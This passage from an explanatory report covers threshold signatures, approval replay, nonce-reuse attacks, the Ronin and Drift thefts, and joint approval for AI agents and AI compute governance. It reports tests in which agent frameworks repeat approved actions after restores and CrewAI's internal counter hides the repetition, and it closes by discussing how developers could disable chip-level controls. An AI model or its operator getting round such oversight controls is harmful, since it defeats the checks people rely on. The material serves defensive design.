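An old share doesn't work with new ones, but three old shares from the same epoch still work together. For example, the old shares 10, 2 and 15 still give the key, 5. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* states that old shares "become useless" after a refresh, but this is true only if fewer than k from the same epoch survive. Under a 3-of-5 rule, protecting the key therefore requires that no more than two old shares from any epoch survive, counting stolen shares and those in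 backups.

Raising the threshold has the same limit. In the earlier change from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3, the old shares were 8, 11 and 14. If holders 1 and 2 kept their old shares, they can still calculate 2 × 8 − 11 = 5 and sign without the third officer. The bank cannot detect this because the public key has not changed.

Staff turnover can also leave a complete set of old shares outside the company. Suppose three of the five officers leave in successive years, and the company reshares the key each time. Their last shares come from different epochs and cannot be combined. But if the two who left later also kept the shares they held when the first officer left, the three former officers together have a full set and can sign payments without any current officer.

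### Can a holder prove that a share is gone?

A device can report that it has erased a share, but it cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. An officer may have photographed the share, or the device may have backed it up. Sharma and Srivastava therefore list secure erasure as an assumption of their security analysis.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested protocols in which a device erases its memory at a verifier's request and sends back a proof. The protocols are meant to remove malware from cheap connected devices without special hardware. They were feasible, although slow devices may take several seconds, and none performed best in every setting. But a valid proof covers only the memory of that device, not any copy of a share that it sent elsewhere earlier.

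Quantum physics offers a possible solution because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) describes a scheme in which a holder can destroy a quantum share and produce a certificate of its deletion. After producing a valid certificate, the holder can learn nothing about the secret, even by obtaining the remaining ordinary shares. The scheme works with general access structures. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026), the participants exchange only ordinary messages, and the receiver creates the quantum share on their own quantum device. Officers' phones cannot store quantum states, so the company cannot use either method yet.

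For now, the company can keep shares in hardware that does not export them, exclude them from backups and refresh them often. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes design patterns for institutions, also recommends regular refreshes because even hardened signing devices can leak parts of a share.

### Refresh, resharing or a new key?

| | Departed employee | Stolen device | k shares may have leaked | Main cost |
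|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refresh** | Leaves the employee among the holders | Makes the stolen share stale | Does not help | Holders must exchange messages and erase old shares |
| **Resharing** | Removes the employee from the holders | Makes the stolen share stale and can replace its holder | Does not help | As for a refresh, plus setting up any new holders |
| **Key rotation** | Makes all old shares useless for new payments | Also works, but is rarely necessary | Stops the thief once every verifier rejects the old key | Everyone who relies on the old public key must replace it |

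When an employee leaves, the company should reshare the key among the remaining officers and any replacement. The former employee could then use the old share only with at least k − 1 other old shares from the same epoch. If the company doubts that enough officers erased their old shares, it should rotate the key.

If an officer's phone is stolen, the other officers can refresh their shares and give its replacement a current share. They must first stop trusting the key that the stolen phone uses to receive messages. Otherwise, the thief could receive the refresh values and update the stolen share.

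In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, holders also replace these communication keys in every epoch. Each holder announces a new key and signs the announcement with the old one. A thief with the old key can announce a false replacement, but the real holder's announcement will contradict it and alert the group.

If k shares from the same epoch may have leaked, the company should assume the thief has the whole key and rotate it. If k or more shares leaked in total, but fewer than k from any one epoch, the key is still safe. The company needs reliable dates for the leaks to tell these cases apart, and should rotate the key if it doesn't have them.

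Rotating a key can take a lot of work. On a public blockchain, an ordinary account's address usually depends on its key, so the company would have to move its assets to a new account. For an encrypted backup, the company would have to encrypt the backup again, and the old key would still open any earlier copy the thief had taken.

### Removing a key from the verifier's list

With separate signatures, the company can revoke an officer by removing one public key from the bank's list. The other officers don't have to do anything, and the former officer can keep the private key without endangering new payments. A threshold signature does not allow this because the bank has only the group's public key. Until the company reshares the group's private key, the revoked holder can still sign with k − 1 others. In FROST, the remaining officers' devices can identify the participants and refuse to sign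 with a revoked holder.

Separate keys still need replacing from time to time, because a mobile adversary can collect them too. Porechna points out that a leaked signing key remains compromised until its owner replaces it. But once the verifier rejects the old keys, any surviving copies are useless.

This protection works only if the verifier has the current list. With yesterday's copy, it will accept a key that the company revoked this morning. The company can sign each list and give it a short lifetime, say ten minutes, after which the verifier refuses payments until it receives a new one. An attacker who blocks updates can then delay payments but can't keep a revoked key in use for long.

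Each removal also reduces n, so removing two keys under a 3-of-5 rule leaves a 3-of-3 rule. As with freezing an account, one officer could be allowed to suspend a key immediately, while restoring it or adding a new one would take the usual number of approvals.

### When the company revokes an approver before a payment goes out

Suppose the $2.4 million payment needs approval from two of three officers:

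- At 10:00, the treasurer signs.
- At 10:04, the company revokes the treasurer's key.
- At 10:06, the controller signs.
- At 10:07, the verifier checks the approvals.

If the verifier uses each officer's status at the time of signing, it allows the payment. If it uses their current status, only the controller's approval counts, and the compliance officer must also sign.

Judging approvals at signing seems fair if the treasurer retired at 10:04, but a thief who has the treasurer's key can sign at 10:05 and date the approval 10:00. Schrock warns that comparing the times stated in approvals does not prevent backdating. The company would need a trusted record of when each signature arrived, and even that would not help if the theft happened before 10:00.

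Judging approvals at execution is therefore safer for payments that the company cannot reverse. This may delay a legitimate payment while another officer reviews it. It also lets anyone who can revoke officers block pending payments, so the company should log each revocation and the reason for it.

Schrock requires the executor to repeat every check before acting, and does not let an approval under one version of the policy count under another. The policy includes the list of eligible officers, so removing the treasurer from that list also cancels any approval the controller has already given. Removing only the treasurer's key from the separate key directory does not cancel the controller's approval.

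The verifier also has to process revocations and payments in a definite order. If it checks the list at 10:07:00 and sends the money at 10:07:02, a revocation could arrive in between. It can prevent this by checking the list and committing the payment in one database operation, so that each revocation takes effect either before or after the payment. A revocation that takes effect after the payment cannot reverse it.

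An auditor who reviews the payment a year later should use the list of approvers that was current when the payment was sent. Otherwise, an officer's retirement would appear to invalidate years of legitimate payments. The company therefore has to keep dated copies of the list. Schrock notes that offline verification doesn't provide a trusted signing time or show whether an approver is still enrolled.

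With threshold signatures, the bank cannot make this choice, because a completed signature stays valid whatever happens to the signers. A refresh during the approval process can make the signature fail. In the BLS example, if holder 1 signs with the old share and holders 2 and 3 sign with their new ones, their contributions combine to 66 instead of 8. The company should finish or cancel pending approvals before each refresh.

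### The Ronin theft

Ronin is a blockchain built by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, its bridge to Ethereum released money when five of nine validators (computers that check transactions) signed. Sky Mavis controlled four of the validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation, ran another.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO in November 2021 for help with a surge of users. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

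An attacker who had compromised a Sky Mavis employee gained access to the company's four validators, then used the old permission to obtain Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server. On 23 March, the attacker used the five signatures to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

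Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that the company raised the threshold to eight of nine and replaced its own validators. Ronin had chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. Under the new rule, any two unavailable validators could stop withdrawals.

Sky Mavis's control of four keys and its leftover access to a fifth look at least as important as the small number of validators, which Ronin called the root cause. Without that leftover access, the attacker would have been one signature short. Replacing Axie DAO's key would probably not have helped, because Sky Mavis could have obtained signatures made with the new key in the same way. So when a company revokes an approver, it also has to withdraw any permission to sign on someone else's behalf. If Axie DAO's permission had expired automatically at the end of December, the attacker could not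 have used it in March.

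## How can an old approval be used again, and what stops it?

When two officers approve the $2.4 million payment, they intend the company to pay the supplier once. But a valid signature stays valid, so anyone with a copy can present it again. This is called replay, and the term also covers presenting an approval in a setting the officers did not intend it for. A replay can be an attack or an accident, such as when a payment server loses its connection and tries again.

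How a company prevents reuse depends on what someone is reusing:

| Reused item | Does the mathematics prevent reuse? | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A share submitted to rebuild a key | No, it works for any purpose with k − 1 others from the same epoch | A new key after each rebuild |
| A partial signature | In FROST, yes; in BLS, only for a different message | Devices that never reuse a signing nonce, and messages that never repeat |
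| A completed approval | Only for a different message | A verifier that remembers which approvals it has accepted |

If three officers entered their shares into a machine to open last year's backup, and the machine kept the shares, it could combine them again today without asking the officers.

### Partial signatures and reused signing nonces

A FROST partial signature is valid for only one message and one list of commitments, because the signer's binding factor is a hash of both. If the workflow service saves holder 1's partial signature and adds it to a later session, the finished signature fails verification. It fails even if the two payments are identical, because the other officers' devices have made new commitments.

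BLS has no commitments, so a partial signature depends only on the message and the share. In the earlier example, holder 1 sent 64 for a payment whose hash was 72. If next month's payment produces the same message, the service can reuse the 64 without asking holder 1. Even if the message is unique, the service can hold back a partial signature and complete the full signature weeks later, as long as the holders have not refreshed their shares.

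The greater danger in FROST is that a device reuses a signing nonce, the secret random number that hides its share. Take the simple version with one nonce per signer. Holder 1 has the share 10, the coefficient 3 and the nonce 6, and answers two challenges:

- For the challenge 4, the device sends 6 + 3 × 4 × 10 = 126, which leaves 7 modulo 17.
- For the challenge 9, it sends 6 + 3 × 9 × 10 = 276, which leaves 4.

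An observer who knows neither the nonce r nor holder 1's share x can write 7 = r + 12x and 4 = r + 27x. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves 3 = −15x, which is 3 = 2x modulo 17. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, so the observer learns that x is 27, which is 10 modulo 17.

Reusing a signer's nonces even once is unsafe in FROST. Each signer has two nonces, so two responses made with the same nonces give two equations in three unknowns, and solving them directly takes a third response. But nkohen's *A Practical Attack Against Limited MuSig2 Nonce Reuse* shows that a single reuse is enough to attack MuSig2, a related scheme in which signers also have two nonces. The same algebra applies to FROST's formula.

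In the FROST example, holder 1 had the nonces 2 and 7 and sent 7 for the binding factor 3 and the challenge 4. If the device reused these nonces with the binding factor 5 and the challenge 9, it would send 1. An attacker could then calculate 7 + 3/2 × (7 − 1) = 16, which cancels the second nonce. The result is what holder 1 would have sent with the single nonce 2 and the challenge 5, so the attacker can use the forgery described earlier for the one-nonce version. nkohen estimates that the forgery takes about 2³⁷ operations with 256 sessions, which is practical on modern computers.

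Even correctly written software can reuse a nonce if someone restores a backup. A FROST device must store its nonces between the two rounds. Suppose the treasurer's phone backs itself up after round one, signs a payment and deletes the nonces. Restoring the backup brings the nonces back, and the phone may then use them for another payment. Copying a virtual machine can also cause reuse, because both copies may hold the same unused nonces.

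*RFC 9591*, CFRG's published FROST specification, forbids signers to use a nonce more than once and requires them to delete it after signing. As an extra safeguard, it allows the coordinator to keep a list of commitments it has seen. The list does not protect against a dishonest coordinator, and deleting a nonce from a phone leaves any copy in the phone's backup. The company should therefore exclude nonces from backups and have each device discard unused nonces when it restarts. The device can replace them by repeating round one.

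### What the officers should sign

A completed approval passes the mathematical check every time, whether it consists of separate signatures or one threshold signature. The officers therefore need to sign a message that lets the verifier recognise a replay:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Action digest** | The hash of this $2.4 million payment | Use for a different payment |
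| **Policy version** | The hash of the current 2-of-3 policy | Use after the company has changed the rule |
| **Intended verifier** | The main payment system | Use at a subsidiary's payment system |
| **Approval nonce** | A random 32-byte number | A second use for the same payment |
| **Expiry** | 10:15 today | Use after the facts may have changed |

An approval nonce is public, unlike a signing nonce. The verifier can check the other fields against the payment, its own settings and the clock, but the nonce is useful only if the verifier keeps a record of the nonces it has already accepted.

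Even with more elaborate cryptography, a system still has to record used nonces. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), agents attach a zero-knowledge proof to each request to show that it is authorised without revealing the private details behind it. The proof cannot show whether someone has presented it before, so a gateway has to store the used nonces.

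In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) simulated replay attacks on AP2, a protocol in which a user signs a "mandate" that lets an agent pay. According to the paper, AP2 requires a signature and an expiry time but does not require verifiers to reject a mandate that has already been used. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry time stopped none of the simulated replays. One that also checked the nonce (a single-use value) and the context, such as the merchant and the task, stopped them all. Neither extra check was enough alone. For example, a nonce does not stop the first use of a mandate at the wrong merchant.

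These rates follow almost directly from the design, because a verifier that doesn't check for reuse can't detect it. The timing measurements are more informative. The full check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second. The verifier can also delete an approval's nonce once the approval expires, because the expiry check will then reject it. With a five-minute expiry and 10,000 payments a second, the verifier would need to store only about three million nonces.

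### Accepting an approval only once

A verifier that looks up a nonce and then marks it as used in a separate step can still accept the same approval twice. If two copies of a request arrive together, two processes may both look up the nonce before either has marked it. The verifier has to check and mark the nonce in one indivisible (atomic) operation, so that the second process finds the nonce already used and stops.

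In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) found this fault in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents that can pause a run until a person approves the next step. When someone delivered an approval again after the run had finished, LangGraph ignored it. But when several processes delivered the same approval at once, each carried out the action. The duplication was complete in 36 of 40 test settings and at least 93% in the rest. Slower actions left more time for a duplicate to get through. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts, and in all ten repetitions only one process went ahead.

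The paper also reports that when a person answered the same request twice, first with yes and then with no, LangGraph recorded the second answer but acted on the first. In all 80 test runs with live AI models, an edited second answer made the agent repeat the action with the old value. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, who has not yet made the test code public.

A shared database also matters if a company has more than one verifier. Suppose it runs payment servers in two cities, each with its own list of used nonces. If both receive the approval, each finds the nonce unused, marks it on its own list and pays the supplier $2.4 million. Schrock therefore promises single use only within one "atomic consumption domain", meaning verifiers that share one record of what they have accepted.

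The company can give both servers a shared record, but the servers must then refuse payments whenever they cannot reach it. Or the officers can name one server in the "intended verifier" field, so that the other rejects the approval. If the named server breaks down, the officers have to sign again.

### Retries and restored backups

Suppose the executor sends the payment instruction at 10:07 and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may or may not have paid. If the executor marks the approval as used only after hearing from the bank, a retry could pay the supplier twice. If it marks the approval first and never retries, the supplier may get nothing. A missed payment is easier to correct than a double payment, but the company can avoid both with the bank's help.

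The executor calculates a payment reference from the approval nonce and uses the same reference for every retry. If the bank has already made a payment with that reference, it returns the original result and sends no more money. The executor gets that result without the verifier accepting the approval a second time.

The agent must not choose the reference that a bank uses to detect duplicate payments, because it may choose a different one when it retries. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. Its software restores it to a state saved before the transfer, so it tries again. A language model rarely produces exactly the same request twice, so the agent invents a new reference and the bank sends another $500. In the experiments, the agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without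 one. These were small tests of one agent with a simulated bank.

Zheng and colleagues propose using another language model to judge whether a restored agent is repeating an earlier action. They had not yet built this, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or be deceived. A reference fixed by the approval doesn't require this judgement. But the reference doesn't help if the agent submits the same invoice as a new request with a new nonce, so the verifier should also reject a second payment for the same invoice number.

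Restoring an agent can also bring back a used approval. In a second experiment, the agent obtained a manager's single-use permission to delete one customer's data, used it, and returned to a saved state in which it still held the permission. A server that checked only the signature accepted the permission again for a different customer in both attempts. A server that kept a record of used permissions refused it. An action digest would also have prevented this, because the manager had approved deleting only the first customer's data.

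The agent's own records may not reveal a duplicate. Khan tested CrewAI, another agent framework, by crashing a run after its first step and then restoring it. CrewAI repeated the first step, but its internal counter ended at the number expected if each step had run once. Only a separate log of outside effects showed the repetition. An auditor should therefore compare the approvals with the bank's statement rather than the agent's records.

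Restoring the verifier's own database is just as risky, because the list of used nonces returns to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing credentials, in which a single-use token reappeared after such a restore. If approvals last at most fifteen minutes, the verifier can wait fifteen minutes after a restore before accepting any. By then, every approval whose nonce was lost in the restore will have expired.

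### Approvals collected early and used late

An approval that can be used only once can still be saved for later. In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain, using signatures they had collected in advance. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, reconstructs the theft from public blockchain records and Drift's own timeline.

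According to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, ordinary Solana transactions expire after roughly 90 seconds. Solana's "durable nonces" let people sign a transaction now and send it later. The signed transaction stays valid until it goes through or whoever controls the nonce changes that nonce, so other signers cannot withdraw their approval.

Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change who controlled the service. BlockSec gives this sequence:

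- **23 March:** Durable-nonce accounts linked to two council members appeared, which indicates that both had already signed something for the attacker.
- **27 March:** Drift replaced a council member, which invalidated the signatures collected under the old arrangement.
- **30 March:** A new account showed that the attacker had again obtained two signatures.
- **1 April:** The attacker submitted the signed transactions, took control and emptied the service in 31 withdrawals over about twelve minutes.

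BlockSec found no sign that anyone had stolen the members' keys and concluded that misleading requests had led the members to sign. The details of the deception were uncertain because BlockSec published two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full account.

A record of used nonces would have made no difference, because the attacker needed each signature only once. Changing the council cancelled the old signatures, much as a new policy version would, but the attacker collected more. A short expiry would have forced the attacker to deceive two members and act within minutes, which is harder but might still be possible for a prepared attacker.

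BlockSec also recommends a timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution, which Drift did not have. A company could require that a change of administrator take effect between 24 and 48 hours after the last approval. During the delay, the verifier should notify every officer and let any of them cancel the change. The verifier can cancel it by marking the approval nonce as used. A day may be too long to delay an urgent payment, but few companies need to replace an administrator within minutes.

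### Time windows and the order of signing

Schrock's quorum draft requires every later approval to carry a time within a set window of the first, 900 seconds by default. A thief who has obtained the controller's approval therefore has little time to compromise the treasurer too. But the window does not limit the time between the last approval and the payment. Two approvals signed five minutes apart would still fit the window a month later, so they also need an expiry time.

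Signers can backdate their approvals, so the draft does not treat the stated times as proof that an approval is recent. It leaves the verifier to enforce the expiry with a trusted clock and to keep track of used approvals.

A verifier can get better evidence of when a device signed by issuing the approval nonce itself. If it draws a random number at 10:00 and receives a signature over that number at 10:06, the device must have signed between those times, even if the record gives a different time. A serial number would not work, because an attacker could predict it and collect signatures in advance.

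Some companies also want approvals in a particular order, for example with the treasurer deciding only after the controller has checked the invoice. Earlier versions of the draft tried to prove this order by including a hash of the controller's record in the treasurer's record. But that hash covered only the text the controller was going to sign, not the signature. The workflow service could therefore write both records at 10:00, get the treasurer's signature at 10:01 and the controller's at 10:05, then present them in the required order and pass every check.

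The revision of 6 September 2026 fixes this with the method described earlier, in which the treasurer signs a hash that also covers the controller's signature. Verifiers that require this stronger proof must reject chains of the old kind. The company cannot upgrade an old chain by relabelling it, so the officers have to sign again. Schrock says the new construction has no formal proof yet. It also shows only the order in which the officers signed, not when, so the signatures could be weeks old.

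### How long should an approval last?

Tsipursky's opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* suggests that an approval lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one lasting all afternoon. In his example, an employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different destination. The approval would still be valid under a five-minute expiry, so he also wants any material change to cancel it. Checking the action digest does this automatically.

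If the expiry is short, a request may expire before enough people have reviewed it. Suppose each of three officers has a 50% chance of answering within fifteen minutes and a 90% chance of answering within four hours, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, half of all requests would expire with a fifteen-minute limit, but only 2.8% would with a four-hour limit. Officers are prompted again after each expired request, and those who have already reviewed a payment may approve it the second time without looking. A strict deadline could also push them to sign before they have finished checking the contract.

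The company can reduce this problem by starting the expiry period after the review. The officers would receive the payment details in the morning, take as long as they need and report when they are ready. Once enough are ready, the verifier issues a nonce and they have fifteen minutes to sign. This adds a step, and officers may start to give the final signature without thinking, so each officer's device should highlight anything that has changed since the review. If the officers cannot be available at the same time, a longer expiry with an easy way to cancel is probably better than repeated requests.

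### Verifying without a connection

An auditor with the right keys and policy can check an approval's signatures, roles and action digest offline, but cannot tell from the approval alone whether another verifier has since accepted it or an officer has cancelled it. This matters more to the executor, which is about to send the money, than to the auditor, who wants to know what the officers signed.

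An executor may also have to work offline, as when a warehouse robot loses its connection before installing an approved software change. If the approval names that robot as the only intended verifier, the robot can prevent a second use by keeping its own list of used nonces. But it can't receive a cancellation while offline, so an approval that lasts two hours could take effect almost two hours after someone has cancelled it. The company should set offline approvals to expire after the longest such delay it can accept, and the robot needs a clock that nobody can turn back.

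## Where is joint approval used, required or proposed for AI systems?

A company can already require a second approver for an agent's payments. European law will require two people to confirm certain biometric matches, but it does not require cryptography. Joint approval for training and releasing AI models is still only a proposal.

| What needs approval | Who approves | What enforces the rule | Status |
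|---|---|---|---|
| A blockchain payment proposed by an agent | A mix of programs and people | Separate signatures or a threshold signature | Deployed technology |
| A high-risk action by a company's agent | One person | A tap on a hardware key | Announced by its vendors in March 2026 |
| A task that passes from agent to agent | Several people in sequence | Linked, signed tokens | Specified, with a k-of-n version planned |
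| Acting on a remote biometric identification | At least two people | EU law | Enacted, but not yet in application |
| A large training run | Governments, auditors or other bodies | Chips that check signatures | Proposed |
| The release of a model | Several oversight bodies | Joint decryption | Proposed |

### Wallets that an agent shares with others

Nobody can reverse a blockchain payment once it is final. Algithami contrasts a blockchain account's private key with the credentials that agents use for web services, which a provider can limit to certain tasks or withdraw.

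Safe's setup, described earlier, gives the agent one of several separate keys. A wallet can also divide a single key into shares. Suppose the company creates a 2-of-3 key for a small trading account, and the agent, the treasurer and a policy service each hold one share. The policy service is a program that checks each payment against the company's rules, such as a daily limit and a list of permitted recipients. If a payment follows the rules, the service adds its partial signature to the agent's, and the money goes out. Otherwise, the service doesn't sign, and the agent needs the treasurer's partial signature.

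A thief who takes over the agent can make only the payments that the service or the treasurer accepts. If the agent's share is lost, the other two holders can still move the money. But the mathematics does not guarantee that a person approves anything, because k is 2 and two of the three holders are programs. Anyone who can edit the service's rules can raise the daily limit and let the agent spend more without the treasurer's approval. A company that wants the treasurer to approve every payment has to require all three shares or build the treasurer's role into the rule.

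The finished signature also does not show which rules the service applied. In a survey of 317 works on agents and blockchains, Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" so that others can check how a wallet enforced its policy.

Both kinds of wallet use technology already deployed elsewhere. Bybit's wallet relied on separate signatures, and custodians use threshold signing. The thefts described earlier show how such wallets fail when people are the signers, but they provide little evidence about wallets that include an agent.

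### One person with a hardware key

In March 2026, IBM described a way to control AI agents. It had developed the method with Auth0, which manages logins, and Yubico, which makes security keys. When an IBM agent proposes an action, a policy engine checks whether it is routine. Routine actions go ahead automatically. For a high-risk action, Auth0 uses a separate channel to ask an authorised person to approve or reject it, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the person also has to tap a YubiKey, a small device that holds a cryptographic key.

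Each request goes to one decision maker, so this is human approval but not joint approval. One deceived or corrupt officer could release the $500,000 alone. A company that wanted two approvers would need to send two requests and have a verifier count the answers.

IBM says the tap is clear proof that "a specific, verified human authorized the action". A touch on a key without a screen proves less than that, as explained earlier. The separate channel helps if the agent does not control the device that displays the request.

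### Approvals that travel with a task

Dalugoda's HDP protocol serves a different purpose, which is to record who authorised a task and which agents handled it. A token that travels with the task holds this record. When one agent passes part of a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third, the last agent may otherwise have no way to tell whether a person authorised the work.

Two people can approve a task jointly by issuing linked tokens, but they have to act in sequence. For example, if the controller must approve first but is on a plane, the treasurer has to wait. As of March 2026, Dalugoda planned to remove this restriction in version 0.2, which would use threshold signatures to let any k of n people approve in any order.

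The plan conflicts with HDP's purpose of recording who authorised a task, because an ordinary threshold signature hides which k holders took part. Collecting separate signatures in any order would remove the delay and still show who signed. HDP only records authorisation, so the system that carries out the task still has to block any action that lacks the required tokens.

According to Dalugoda, the *2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically. Signing an agent's requests is different from signing a person's approval, but a company that wants either may have to add the feature itself.

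### What joint approval costs

Dalugoda puts the time to check one Ed25519 signature at under 0.1 milliseconds, so checking three takes less than 0.3 milliseconds. If the officers take fifteen minutes to answer, the company waits about three million times as long for them as for the signature checks.

The similar view in *AuthGuard-R*, mentioned earlier, is an expectation, not a measurement. The paper suggests measuring computing time in simulation and estimating waiting time with a small user study or a scripted approval service. To save time, a supervisor could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission. An approval for a high-risk action should still name the exact robot, the mission version, the permitted action and an expiry time.

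None of these figures shows whether the approvers stop harmful actions. IBM explains what its arrangement is meant to do, Dalugoda's timings measure computation, and *AuthGuard-R* leaves the waiting times to future experiments. A company that adopts joint approval for its agents will have to measure the benefit itself, for example by planting errors and checking whether the approvers catch them.

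### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

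The organisation that uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned people, the guards may not turn the visitor away on the basis of that match until two qualified people have confirmed it.

The Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are obvious users of these systems, so the exemption could make the rule much less effective.

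The rule does not require signatures, shares or any other cryptography. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. Recital 73, which explains the rule, says that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. It also allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A workflow tool that records two clicks could therefore satisfy the rule, even if an administrator could alter the record.

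The word "separately" may matter more than how the checks are recorded. Like the nurses in the hospital study, an organisation's reviewers could comply with the rule without checking independently, especially if the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the category that includes remote biometric identification.

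### Several signatures to start a training run

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for several parties to share control of the "start switch" for such a training run. The chips would begin work only after every party had signed the proposed computation. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the signing keys. The paper calls this idea speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

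Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent. These security systems require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon before it can be used. They reduce the risk that one person's mistake or malice leads to a strike.

Permissive action links show that governments have accepted joint control where a single error could be catastrophic, but they are a weaker technical precedent for controlling training runs. A permissive action link protects a known object in military custody, whereas a training run uses chips that usually belong to private companies and also do harmless work. The proposed signatures would also approve one specific computation rather than unlock a resource, so the chips would have to check that they were running the computation the parties had signed.

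Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises a more detailed design by the researcher James Petrie, which controls the amount of computing instead:

1. Each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block has an allowance of computation.
2. When the allowance runs out, the block disables an essential part of the chip.
3. The block produces a fresh random number, which works like an approval nonce.
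4. A licensing authority signs a new licence, the block checks the signature, and the chip continues.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In related work, Petrie and colleagues propose that a licence should need approval from all or a majority of a group of governments.

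Threshold signatures would fit this design well. Each block would check one ordinary signature, however many governments took part in signing. Petrie's design stores the public keys permanently in the chip. The governments could reshare the key to admit a new member without replacing any hardware, but they could not rotate it. Anyone who obtained k shares from one epoch could license every chip that relied on that key for as long as the chip worked.

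### How close is this to working?

Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Joint cryptographic control of training runs gets the lowest rating, speculative. According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype. Researchers still have to work out who should hold the keys, how to manage them, what happens when a signatory does not answer, and how much delay the signatures would add.

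Chips that switch off without a licence rank one level higher. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If the firms started now, such chips would become common between 2032 and 2034.

A version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could arrive sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the necessary research would take less than a year, but rates the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low.

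Ansari's ratings are one researcher's assessment of published work. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings do not cover what chip companies may have built in private, and they are not based on tests because there is no prototype to test.

### Joint control of a finished model

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run the model on suitable hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore describe "model locking", in which a secure processor encrypts the weights before they leave the chip. The developer can still train and test the model on the original chips, but running it elsewhere requires a decryption key from an oversight body. In a more advanced version, several parties would have to authorise the release jointly.

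They could do this by rebuilding a divided key, but the key would then be exposed. A safer method uses the same arithmetic as threshold BLS. Suppose five organisations hold the toy shares of the private key 5, whose public key is 14, under a 3-of-5 rule. All results are again modulo 103:

- **Locking:** The chip draws a random number, 7. It encrypts the weights with 14⁷ = 8 and stores 8⁷ = 72 beside them. It then deletes the 7.
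- **Releasing:** Holders 1, 2 and 3 raise 72 to the power of their shares and send the results, 64, 34 and 100. As in the BLS example, these combine to 8, which unlocks the weights.

Nobody assembles the private key, and the chip draws a different random number for each model, so the organisations can release one model without unlocking the next.

Joint decryption controls only the first release of the weights. Whoever receives the unlocked weights can copy them, and the organisations cannot recall the copies by refreshing their shares. The organisations could instead send their decryption contributions only to approved chips that never export unencrypted weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it promising to keep weights inside one secure, closely monitored data centre.

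Either approach depends on the security of the place where the model runs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. That level is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest insiders.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that model locking does not prevent the developer from misusing the model internally, and recommend combining it with limits on training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists shared control of models and tamper-resistant hardware as unsolved problems.

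### Can a developer get round the controls?

A developer that owns the chips has plenty of time to attack them. If it can disable the part that checks signatures, it no longer needs anyone's approval. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a protected area in Intel processors. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracts a chip's private key could fake reports of the chip's location.

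Ansari replies that the hardware does not have to be impossible to open, as long as inspectors can tell that someone has opened it. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. Some designs also put the chip in an enclosure that detects tampering and then erases the chip's secrets or permanently disables it. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start without waiting for new chips, but they cannot watch every data centre all the time.

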